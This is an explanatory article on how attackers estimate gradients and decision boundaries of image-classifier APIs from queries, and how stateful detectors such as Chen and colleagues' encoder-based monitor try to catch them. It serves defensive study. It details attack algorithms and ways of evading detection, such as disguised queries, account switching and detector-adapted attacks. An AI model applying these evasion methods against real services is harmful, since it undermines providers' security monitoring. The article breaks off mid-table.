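# Detecting queries that probe a model API for gradients and decision boundaries

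## What a model API hides and what an attacker tries to recover

Many companies sell access to a machine-learning model without handing over the model. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph or an email, to an application programming interface (API), and the company's server returns an answer. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on the server, as do its gradients, which describe how its output would change if the input changed slightly. With the gradients, an attacker could quickly compute inputs that the model gets wrong. Attackers can estimate them by sending many slightly different inputs and comparing the answers, and the provider can watch its traffic for that pattern. Researchers usually call this monitoring stateful detection, because the monitor keeps a record (a "state") of earlier queries and checks each new query against it.

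Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the basic ideas are easiest to see there.

### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function from an input x to a list of probabilities, one for each class. For an image, x is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and the output might be 99.9% "airplane" and 0.1% "cat". f(x) denotes the label, the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches from one class to another. With two classes, it lies where both have a probability of one half.

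For each number in the input x, the gradient has an entry that gives the rate at which an output changes as that number grows. Attackers mostly care about the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is, because they want to increase the loss.

An adversarial example is an input x' that lies close to x but receives a different label:

f(x') ≠ f(x) and d(x, x') ≤ ε

Here d measures distance and ε is a small limit. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, use essentially this definition and explain that a small enough ε ensures an altered image of a dog still shows a dog, so a new label must be a mistake. For images, a common limit is a change of at most 8 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

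With white-box access, which includes the weights and gradients, such inputs are cheap to compute. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did it in one step:

x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Every pixel's value changes by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Backpropagation, also used to train the network, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass.

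Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why changes this small can flip an answer. A linear model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and every input moves by ε in the worst direction, the total shifts by ε·m·n. Suppose m is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, so the total shifts by about 1.5. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, so the same invisible change shifts the total by about 75. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its pushes tend to cancel out. An attacker needs the gradient because it shows which way to push each pixel.

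In their experiments, this single step, with ε at 0.25, raised the error rate of a simple handwritten-digit classifier to 99.9%. Later white-box attacks repeat the step hundreds or thousands of times and succeed with smaller perturbations. The weakness persists after a decade of work, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness to small bounded perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

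### What the API holds back

Black-box access means a user can only send inputs and read outputs. How much an attacker can learn depends on what the provider returns.

With score access, the API returns the class probabilities. The attacker cannot run backpropagation, but learns something about the gradient when a small change to a few pixels moves the probability of "cat" from 0.1% to 0.12%. With label-only access, the API returns only a label, such as "airplane". A tiny change to the image almost never changes that label unless the image is close to the decision boundary.

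Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) argue in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that switching from probabilities to labels does not make a model more robust. The model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before the switch, and the attacker just has "fewer clues" about where the errors lie.

Withholding scores makes an attack harder, but better methods make it easier again. In *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues ran a range of attacks on an undefended classifier of small photographs. The NES attack needed about 12,600 queries on average with score access. Its label-only version needed about 67,000 and succeeded less often. But HopSkipJump, a different label-only attack, needed only about 1,200 and succeeded every time. The comparison is rough because the attacks did not all use the same distance measure. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge had already shown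 in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that labels alone were enough to find perturbations nearly as small as those of the best white-box attacks. They also used their method on two commercial recognition models, one for brands and one for celebrities.

### Gradient masking and stateful detection

In the research literature, "gradient masking" normally means a defence built into the model. The term causes some confusion because it sounds like something an API provider does. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines it as any defence that breaks attack algorithms by making the gradient useless, for instance tiny, noisy or wrong in direction. The model still misclassifies some inputs, but an attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient.

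This defence has a bad record. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on the effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. When computing gradients, they replaced steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations, and they averaged over any randomness a defence added. Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, traced vanishing gradients to numerical rounding in models that were almost perfectly confident. A modified loss function avoided the problem.

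Keeping gradients private is simpler, because the provider leaves the model unchanged and only withholds the directions in which it is sensitive. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), who introduced the term gradient masking, point out that this approach has the same flaw, since an attacker can discover those directions "by other means". Some of those means involve querying the provider's own server, so secrecy is more useful if the provider has a detector that can notice such attempts.

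Chen and colleagues proposed stateful detection as a new class of defence in 2019. The name is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026).

### Three routes to white-box information

An attacker without white-box access can make up for it in three ways, and they differ greatly in what the provider gets to see.

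The most direct method, a query-based attack, is to estimate the gradient or the position of the decision boundary from the target's answers. The attacker sends variations on one image, works out from the answers which direction looks promising, moves a little that way and repeats the process. Li and colleagues say this usually takes between a thousand and a million queries. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. The queries cluster around one image, and the attacker needs a new set for the next image.

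In model extraction, the attacker collects the target's answers on a varied set of inputs and trains a surrogate model to imitate them. The attacker then has white-box access to the surrogate. Papernot and colleagues tried this on digit classifiers they had trained on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, starting from 100 images and using only the returned labels. After 800 queries, adversarial examples computed on the surrogate fooled the Amazon model 96% of the time and the Google model 89% of the time. These were small, easy models, and Li and colleagues point out that the approach works much less well against large ones. Where it works, the attacker can keep producing adversarial examples without sending further training queries.

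An attacker can also borrow gradients from a model that never had any contact with the target. Adversarial examples often carry over between models trained for the same task, so an attacker can prepare one on a surrogate trained on similar data and send only the finished input. Many papers group this with copying, as "transfer-based" or "substitute model" attacks, because both compute the final example on a surrogate. The distinction matters for monitoring because gradient estimation and copying both require many queries to the target, while borrowing may require only the one that submits the finished input. Chen and colleagues call it a zero-query attack and say that their method cannot detect it.

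### Why look at sequences

Researchers tried for years, with little success, to use a simpler defense that inspects each input as it arrives and rejects the adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such detectors, according to NIST's survey of the field. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a reason to expect other detectors of this kind to fail too.

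Tramèr shows how to turn a detector that is reliable up to distance ε into a classifier that resists attacks up to ε/2. Reliable here means that the detector labels the clean image x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Given an altered input at most ε/2 from x, the classifier uses the detector's label if the detector accepts the input. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the altered input for an input the detector accepts, and uses that label instead. The search must succeed because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly.

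The search would take far too long to run in practice, so Tramèr uses it only to test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. A detector that is 90% robust at 8/255 implies a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, but the best known classifier on the same benchmark reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. Tramèr argues that unlimited computing power is unlikely to explain that much robustness because, as far as anyone knows, the limiting factor is data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. Defences have not improved much since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that none yet offers a satisfactory mix of scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

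Tramèr's proof treats a detector as a function of one input, so it doesn't cover a detector with memory, for which the same image can be harmless on its own and suspicious as the four-hundredth near-copy in an hour. Chen and colleagues built their defence on this difference. It tries to detect the process of making an adversarial example rather than the finished example. A query-based attack moves in small steps and has to sample inputs around each one, so its queries resemble one another. In the attacks Li and colleagues ran on a large photograph classifier, consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of ordinary images.

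An attacker who knows about the detector can make the queries less alike, but scattered queries reveal less about any one spot on the boundary. This tradeoff is the defender's main advantage, though it doesn't guarantee detection. Lee and colleagues cite attacks that add random changes to their queries and still get past similarity checks.

### Measuring a detector

Papers on stateful detection report three figures that are easy to mix up. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that the detector flags, where an item may be a query, an account or a batch of traffic. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags at least once before they succeed. Detection coverage is the share of an attack's queries that the detector flags.

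Li and colleagues describe a case that shows why the detection rate alone is not enough. An attack needs 322 answers to succeed. The detector detects it after about 50 queries and the provider bans the account, but the attacker continues from another account. The attacker obtains the adversarial example after sending 328 queries, 6 of which were flagged. The attack counts as detected, so if it were the only one, the detection rate would be 100%. Coverage, the share of its queries that were flagged, is 1.8%.

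Now suppose the same service has 100 honest customers who send 100 queries each, and the detector wrongly flags 10 of those 10,000 queries. The false positive rate is 0.1% per query. If the 10 flags fall on 10 different customers, the rate is 10% per account, and a provider that bans an account at the first flag would lose a tenth of its honest customers.

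## How gradients and boundaries are estimated from queries

The method an attacker uses to estimate the gradient or locate the decision boundary affects how many queries the attack needs and how similar they are. The number and similarity of the queries determine how easily a stateful detector can spot the attack.

### One number at a time

Suppose the API returns scores, and let F(x) be the probability the attacker wants to raise, say that of "cat". The textbook way to find one entry of the gradient is the two-sided finite difference. The attacker raises the i-th number in the image by a small amount h, lowers it by h in a second query, and compares the answers:

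slope for number i ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, so only the i-th number changes. If h is 0.01 and the two answers are 0.503 and 0.497, the slope is 0.006 / 0.02 = 0.3.

Estimating each entry of the gradient takes two queries. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images, contains 3,072 numbers, so its full gradient requires 6,144 queries. The attacker needs a new gradient for each small step, so a hundred steps would require 614,400 queries.

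Estimating a gradient one input value at a time is impractical for larger images. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) report that a single gradient takes 536,406 queries for an image of 299 by 299 pixels.

### Random directions

Ilyas and colleagues avoided this cost with natural evolution strategies (NES), a method borrowed from general optimisation. NES changes every number in the image at once, in a random direction u, and then tries the exact opposite change. After n such pairs, the estimate of the gradient is

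g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and σ sets the spacing, as h did before. The difference in brackets, divided by 2σ, is the slope along uᵢ. Multiplying that slope by uᵢ gives a vector, and the estimate is the average of these vectors.

For example, suppose an image has only two numbers, F is 0.5 at the current point, the true gradient is (3, 1), and σ is 0.01. The first random direction is (1, 1). Queries at one step of σ forward and back along it return 0.54 and 0.46, so the slope is 0.08 / 0.02 = 4, and multiplying the direction by the slope gives the arrow (4, 4). The second direction is (1, −1). Its queries return 0.52 and 0.48, so the slope is 2 and the arrow is (2, −2). The average of the two arrows is (3, 1), which equals the true gradient.

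That draw was lucky because the two directions happened to be at right angles and equally long. Had the second direction been (0.5, 1), its slope would have been 2.5, its arrow (1.25, 2.5) and the average about (2.6, 3.3). This estimate still points uphill, but it is about 33 degrees off and overstates the second number's importance. No single arrow can point downhill, since a negative slope reverses it, but each arrow has a random sideways part that only averaging removes.

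In a real image the sideways parts dominate. A useful measure is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For n pairs in an image of d numbers, it is roughly

1 / √(1 + (d + 1)/n)

With 25 pairs of queries on a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.09. With 3,072 pairs it is about 0.71, although the same 6,144 queries could have given a nearly exact gradient by estimating one coordinate at a time. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) also finds that random directions of this kind give less accurate gradients than linear interpolation for an equal number of samples.

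A poor gradient estimate is often good enough for an attack. A cosine similarity of 0.09 with the true gradient is about five times what a random guess typically gives, and the effects of small changes to thousands of pixels add up. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which an attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after recovering the right sign for only the largest 20 to 30% of gradient entries.

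Ilyas and colleagues used 50 test images per step. They tested targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label, on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps, and 99.2% of attacks succeeded. That is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate a single gradient one number at a time.

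### Why the test points must lie close together

A gradient is the slope at one point. Two test points that are far apart give the average slope between them, which may be quite different.

Suppose that the probability of "cat" follows an S-shaped curve as one pixel gets brighter, and that the slope at the current point is 2.5. Test points 0.01 to either side give an estimate of 2.50. Test points 0.5 to either side reach the flat ends of the S, and the estimate drops to 0.99. Suppose also that the probability rises in a straight line with a slope of 1 as a second pixel gets brighter. Wide spacing estimates that slope correctly. It therefore distorts the direction of the gradient as well as its length, because the attacker would conclude that the two pixels matter about equally when the first matters two and a half times as much.

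Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, measured the effect on real classifiers. They estimated gradients with different spacings between queries, followed each one and recorded how much the model's loss rose. The loss rose less when the spacing was wider, so an attacker who scatters queries to avoid a detector gets less accurate gradient estimates.

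The step h also has a lower limit. If the API rounds its scores to three decimals, each score can be off by up to 0.0005. With h at 0.001, the formula divides by 0.002, so rounding alone can shift the estimated slope by up to 0.5. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for noisy functions in general and derives how many samples, and what sampling radius, each method needs. Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph.

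### When the API returns only labels

An attacker with label-only access cannot see the score F, but can estimate it by making many copies of a test image, adding tiny random changes to each, and counting the labels the model returns. If 30 of 50 copies are labeled "cat", the image's stand-in score for "cat" is 0.6.

Estimating scores from labels multiplies the number of queries needed. Chen and colleagues used four test points per gradient estimate and 50 labels around each point, so every estimate took 200 queries. The scores are also imprecise. When the true share is one half, an estimate from 50 labels is typically off by about 7 percentage points, far more than the differences between neighbouring test points that the attacker wants to detect. Cutting that error to a tenth would take a hundred times as many labels.

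Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more queries an attack on the same ImageNet classifier needs when the API returns less information. When the API returned only the top label and its score, the median rose from 11,550 queries to 49,624. When it returned labels alone, the median was 2.7 million and the success rate fell to 90%. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the price they quote for one commercial image service in 2018, 2.7 million queries would have cost about $6,500.

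Counting labels also works only near the decision boundary, because elsewhere all 50 copies get the same label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that label-only attacks have to search within that narrow region.

### Following the boundary

Boundary-following methods start with any image that already gets the wrong label, however different it looks from the original. Random noise often works for an untargeted attack, and a photograph of the target class works for a targeted one. The label must change somewhere between this image and the original. The attacker finds that place by repeatedly querying the midpoint and keeping the half in which the label changes. Ten queries narrow the location to about a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker then stays near the boundary and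 looks for a part of it that is closer to the original.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues uses a random walk to move a misclassified image closer to the original. Each round starts with a small sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, the attacker tries a small step towards the original and keeps it if the label stays wrong. The attacker also uses the results of the sideways steps to adjust the step size. If the boundary is nearly straight at that scale, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them. The inward steps usually have to shrink as the image approaches the original, so many of the later queries are almost identical.

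This method needs no scores or gradients, but it discards the information from failed steps. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced HopSkipJump, a hybrid that uses the failures too. It finds a point on the boundary by binary search, then queries a batch of random points around it. The attack takes the direction from the boundary point to each random point, reverses it if the model returns the original label, and averages all the directions to estimate the direction of the gradient.

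Suppose the true gradient direction at a boundary point is (1, 0). A test point offset by (0.8, 0.6) gets the wrong label, so the attacker keeps that offset. A test point offset by (−0.6, 0.8) gets the original label, so the attacker reverses the offset to (0.6, −0.8). The average is (0.7, −0.1), about 8 degrees from the true direction. The attacker steps in that direction, halves the step until the label is wrong, and then returns to the boundary by binary search. The batch of test points grows from 100 in the first round to 500 by the twenty-fifth.

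The test points must again be close to the boundary point. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the error caused by the spacing between them grows with the square of the spacing and the square of the number of values in the image. They therefore set the spacing to the boundary point's current distance from the original image, divided by the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image, the spacing is about one three-thousandth of that distance.

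A related family of attacks searches for the direction from the original input in which the decision boundary is closest. Measuring the distance to the boundary in one direction takes a full binary search, but checking whether a slightly different direction is better takes only one query. The attacker moves the old distance in the new direction and checks the label. If the label has flipped, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

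Recording only whether the boundary gets nearer or farther in each direction loses little accuracy compared with measuring each slope exactly. According to a formula that Xu and colleagues use, 200 directions at right angles to one another on a CIFAR-10 image give an estimate with a typical cosine of about 0.20 to the true gradient. Measuring all 200 slopes exactly would raise the cosine to about 0.26, but would take many times as many queries.

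### Query counts and closeness without a defence

The table gives the number of queries these attacks needed when nothing blocked them. The figures are averages unless marked otherwise.

| Test | Attack | Answers returned | Images | Queries per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | NES | scores | ImageNet | 11,550 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | NES | labels | ImageNet | 2,700,000 (median) |
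| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | NES | labels | CIFAR-10 | 325,200 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | Boundary Attack | labels | CIFAR-10 | 14,720 |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | Boundary Attack | labels | CIFAR-10 | 6,082 |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | HopSkipJump | labels | CIFAR-10 | 1,205 |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | HopSkipJump | labels | ImageNet | 12,402 |

Rows from different tests are hard to compare. Li and colleagues, for example, stopped every run at 100,000 queries, so they could not have recorded an average as high as the 325,200 queries NES needed in 2019. Comparisons within one test are safer, such as Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's test of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack on the same CIFAR-10 images. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump had changed no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels in about 70% of cases. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate.

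Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than ordinary images in 2,000 random pairs. Using random pairs makes the gap look wider than it would in real traffic, because customers also send successive video frames or several photographs of one object.

A stricter comparison uses Chen and colleagues' figures for each image's nearest neighbours. In the label-only NES attack, the copies around a test image were on average 0.032 away from it. Only about one in a thousand ordinary CIFAR-10 images had 50 neighbours at an average distance below 5.07, which is still more than 150 times as far. However, CIFAR-10 is a varied collection, and a customer's own photographs may be much more alike.

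### The shorter trails of 2025 and 2026

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote in 2019 that a platform might treat many similar queries made in a short time as fraud, which would filter out inefficient attacks. Attacks have since become far more efficient.

Some recent methods extract more information from each query. Xu and colleagues add momentum, so the attack steps ahead in its recent direction before it estimates the next gradient, and they report needing fewer queries than 13 earlier attacks. Other methods do part of the work offline on surrogate models, where the provider can't see the queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogates to help choose which directions to test, and Xu and colleagues offer a version of their attack that does the same.

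The attacks that save the most queries don't estimate gradients. RayS, a method from 2020, changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, and searches for the best pattern of increases and decreases. It reverses the direction of change in a large block of pixels, keeps the reversal if the boundary gets closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. Liu and colleagues improved on this by computing a better first pattern from the image, without any queries, and by flipping groups of pixels that fit that pattern.

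The comparison used an ImageNet classifier with label-only access and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 5% of its range. RayS averaged 522 queries, ADBA, a later refinement of RayS, averaged 249, and the new attack averaged 180. All three succeeded on every image when allowed 5,000 queries. Most runs of the new attack took far fewer queries than its average, with a median of 39 and 66% succeeding within 100.

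On four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's and Baidu's, successful attacks averaged about 20 queries at the same limit and 16 at twice that limit. Success rates ranged from 75% to 100%.

These were untargeted attacks, which are easier than the targeted ones of 2018 and 2019, so the drop from hundreds of thousands of queries to dozens partly reflects an easier task. The attack also did worse against ImageNet classifiers trained on adversarial examples, succeeding on only about half of the images within 1,000 queries. But an attacker who will accept any wrong label now typically needs only a few dozen queries against an ordinary classifier.

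An attack that uses fewer queries gives a detector less evidence. Liu and colleagues also ran the attacks, with a budget of 100 queries, against Blacklight, Li and colleagues' detector. Blacklight flagged every HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA attack, after an average of 9, 5 and 2 queries respectively. It flagged the new attack in about 77% of cases, after an average of 20 queries. The new attack succeeded on about a quarter of the images, with an average of 17 queries per success. A version that Liu and colleagues adapted to the detector succeeded on 43% of the images, and Blacklight flagged none of its runs.

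The detector that Chen and colleagues built in 2019 compares each query with the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account, so it cannot flag anything in an account's first 50 queries. The new attacks take a median of 39 queries, so more than half would finish before the detector could flag them.

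## Comparing each query with the account's earlier queries

Chen and colleagues designed their 2019 detector for a service where every customer needs an account. It runs alongside the classifier and keeps a separate query store for each account. When a new image arrives, the detector works through five steps:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, converts the image into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 earlier queries from the same account whose lists are closest to the new one.
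3. It averages the 50 distances.
4. If the average is below a fixed threshold, it flags the new query as part of an attack.
5. After a flag, it clears the account's store, and the provider acts on the account, usually by closing it.

Distance here means straight-line distance. The detector subtracts one list from the other, squares the 256 differences, adds the squares and takes the square root. The number of neighbours, usually written k, is 50 here.

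Suppose k is 3, the encoder produces only two numbers per image, and the threshold is 1.44. The new query is encoded as (0, 0) and the account's earlier queries as (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (6, 8), which are 1, 1, 2 and 10 away. The three smallest distances average 1.33, which is below the threshold, so the detector flags the new query. The fourth earlier query is an unrelated picture and doesn't affect the result. An attacker therefore can't hide an attack just by mixing in ordinary pictures, as long as the store still holds the earlier attack queries. The provider decides how long queries stay in the store, and can keep either those from a fixed period or a fixed number of them.

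*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes stateful detectors by the same four choices: how to summarise a query, whose earlier queries to store, how to measure similarity and what to do after a match.

### Why the detector needs an encoder

Chen and colleagues give two reasons not to compare images by the distance between their pixel values, which is the simplest method.

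Pixel distance is easy to fool. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.05 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image makes the picture only slightly brighter but moves it by 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.77. That is more than half the threshold of 5.07 that a version of the detector using pixel distance would have. A person would still see the same photograph after a slight shift or rotation, but the distance can change a lot because most pixels take on the value of a neighbour.

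The other reason to compare encodings instead of pixels is storage. Comparing pixels would require the provider to keep a full copy of every query, which takes more space and puts customers' privacy at risk. An encoding of 256 numbers at two bytes each takes up 512 bytes, while an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 bytes and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels about 150,000. Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute at the time. If a customer sent that many for 100 hours, the encodings would take up about 5.5 gigabytes, which Chen and colleagues estimated would cost the provider $0.14 a month to store.

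To make the encoder, they took a small network that already classified CIFAR-10 images with 76% accuracy and replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers. They then trained it on pairs of images. In a positive pair, one image is an edited copy of the other, for example rotated, cropped, shifted or brightened. A negative pair consists of two different photographs. Training minimises a contrastive loss:

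L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

Here eᵢ and eₚ are the encodings of a positive pair, eⱼ and eₙ are those of a negative pair, and the double bars stand for distance. The margin m is √10, or about 3.16.

The first term grows with the distance between the encodings of an image and its edited copy, so training pulls them together. The second term penalises different photographs whose encodings are closer than the margin. If the encodings are 2 apart, the penalty is 10 − 2² = 6. If they are more than 3.16 apart, there is no penalty, because the detector only needs different photographs to be clearly separate.

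The provider has to keep the encoder secret. An attacker who had a copy could check in advance which queries the detector would flag.

### Choosing the threshold and the number of neighbours

Chen and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary images. They imagined a user sending all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in random order, and chose the threshold at which the detector would flag 0.1% of them, or 50 images. Feng and colleagues give this threshold as 1.44. Chen and colleagues add that a real service may need a lower false positive rate. A shuffled collection is also an easier test than some real customers' queries, such as the security-camera stills that Lee and colleagues mention.

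Training pushes different photographs at least 3.16 apart, but the threshold is less than half that margin because the encoder is imperfect. In a collection of 50,000 images, a few ordinary photographs still have 50 neighbours at an average distance below 1.44.

A larger k allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate. Large photograph collections usually contain some near-duplicates, and if k were 1, the threshold would have to be very low to avoid flagging them. Far fewer photographs have 50 close neighbors. A higher threshold forces the attacker to spread the queries out more, which makes the gradient estimates less accurate.

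A larger k also has drawbacks. The detector can't flag anything until the account's store holds k queries, and averaging over more neighbours takes more computation. Chen and colleagues chose a k of 50 because the threshold rose steeply until k reached about 50 and then began to level off.

### Tests with ordinary attacks

With k at 50, the detector can flag at most one query in 51. It needs 50 stored queries before it can judge the next one, and after each flag it starts again with an empty store. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful detection of adversarial reprogramming*, write this limit as

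D ≤ ⌊Q / (k + 1)⌋

where D is the number of detections, Q is the number of queries, and the brackets mean rounding down. If k were 3, for example, ten queries could cause at most two detections, the first on the fourth query and the second on the eighth at the earliest.

In an experiment, clearing the stored queries has the same effect as the attacker moving to a new account. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the defence by how many times it detects an attack before the attack succeeds, which is roughly the number of accounts the attacker uses up.

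The experiment used a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy and gave the attacker access only to its labels. The attacker had to make the classifier return a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05. Label-only NES and the Boundary Attack both succeeded every time, because the experiment allowed the attacker to continue after each detection. On average, NES was detected 6,377 times per successful attack, and the Boundary Attack was detected 288 times.

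Both detection counts are almost exactly the number of queries divided by 51. NES sent 325,200 queries on average, which gives about 6,376, and the Boundary Attack sent 14,720, which gives about 289. The detector therefore fired about as often as its design allowed, so a better encoder could not have raised either count. NES caused 22 times as many detections as the Boundary Attack because it sent 22 times as many queries.

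### Tests with disguised queries

An attacker who knows about the detector can alter each image before sending it, so that the queries look less alike. Chen and colleagues tested several such attacks. For comparison, they ran the disguised NES attacks against a version of the detector that used pixel distance instead of the encoder.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Most detections possible | Detections with encoder | Detections with pixel distance |
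|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, no disguise | 100% | 325,200 | 6,376 | 6,377 | not given |
| NES, mild brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 265 | 264 | 263 |
| NES, strong brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 480 | 481 | 60 |
| NES, learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 263 | 97 | 12 |
| Boundary Attack, no disguise | 100% | 14,720 | 289 | 288 | not given |
| Boundary Attack, learned disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 671 | 240 | not given |

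The query and detection counts are averages over successful attacks. The column of maximum possible detections gives the average number of queries divided by 51. Two of the measured detection counts are slightly above this maximum because of rounding.

Mild edits made no difference to either version of the detector. They moved the images by less than the pixel-distance threshold, so even the pixel-distance version flagged nearly as often as it could. With strong changes to brightness, contrast or scale, the encoder version still caught as much as the design allowed, while the pixel-distance version made only 12% to 23% as many detections.

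The most effective disguise used a neural network trained to make copies of an image look different from one another without changing the classifier's answer. With this disguise, NES succeeded 76% of the time but still caused 97 detections on average, compared to 12 with pixel distance.

Most of the fall from 6,377 detections to 97 came from sending fewer queries. Chen and colleagues had also set the disguised attack to use far fewer samples for each estimate. Even without a disguise, this shorter attack could have caused at most 263 detections, about 24 times fewer than the original. The disguise reduced the number by a further factor of 2.7.

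The averages leave out failed attempts, so they understate how many accounts an unreliable attack needs. One hybrid attack, which trained a small surrogate model on the target's answers, averaged only 82 detections per successful attempt. But it succeeded only 14% of the time, on the easier task of reaching the classifier's second most likely label. It sent 8,192 queries in every attempt, so if failed attempts caused as many detections as successful ones, an attacker would use up nearly 600 accounts for each adversarial example.

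These tests all assumed label-only access. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that a version of NES with score access succeeded against their detector, so a provider that returns probabilities cannot rely on the results above. They also point out that the detector only protects particular images. An attacker who wants any misclassified picture can send unrelated photographs until the classifier misclassifies one. If the classifier is 92% accurate, this takes about 13 photographs on average.

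Researchers claimed that several later designs stopped every query-based attack. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested a range of stateful detectors and found weaknesses, some shared between detectors and others specific to each system. An attack designed to exploit these weaknesses was detected much less often and succeeded more often. Randomly cropping and resizing the inputs reduced attack success by up to 26.5%.

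### Attackers who change accounts

The main objection to the 2019 detector is that closing an account doesn't stop the attack. In the example from Li and colleagues described earlier, the detector flagged only 6 of 328 queries from an attacker who kept switching accounts. Six was the maximum possible, because the detector can flag at most one query in every 51, and 328 / 51 is about 6.4.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The first detection came after 52 to 54 queries on average, and detection coverage was between 1.0% and 2.1%. The detector did not lower the success rate of any attack. HopSkipJump, for example, succeeded every time with or without it, and label-only NES succeeded 85% of the time in both cases.

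Coverage is low because the detector can flag only one query in 51, or about 2%, and the attacker receives the other 50 answers. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who divided the queries among enough accounts from the start would avoid detection. This takes about as many accounts as using each one until it is banned, so against an undisguised attack the detector works much like a limit of 50 queries per account around any one image.

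Such a limit can still be useful if accounts are expensive. Chen and colleagues' defence assumes that each account has some cost, such as a valid credit card, a phone number or a fee. An attacker may open any number of accounts, but opening 6,377 would be difficult. Li and colleagues reply that fake accounts are cheap and common. Both sides agree on how the detector behaves, so the dispute is about what an account costs and how many an attack needs.

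Newer attacks need far fewer accounts. Feng and colleagues ran six standard attacks against the same detector, without disguising the queries, and allowed the attacker to change accounts. All six succeeded at least 98% of the time:

| Attack | Answers returned | Wrong label required | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | scores | any | 67 | 2 |
| SurFree | labels | any | 146 | 3 |
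| Boundary Attack | labels | any | 680 | 14 |
| NES | scores | a chosen one | 861 | 18 |
| QEBA | labels | a chosen one | 948 | 19 |
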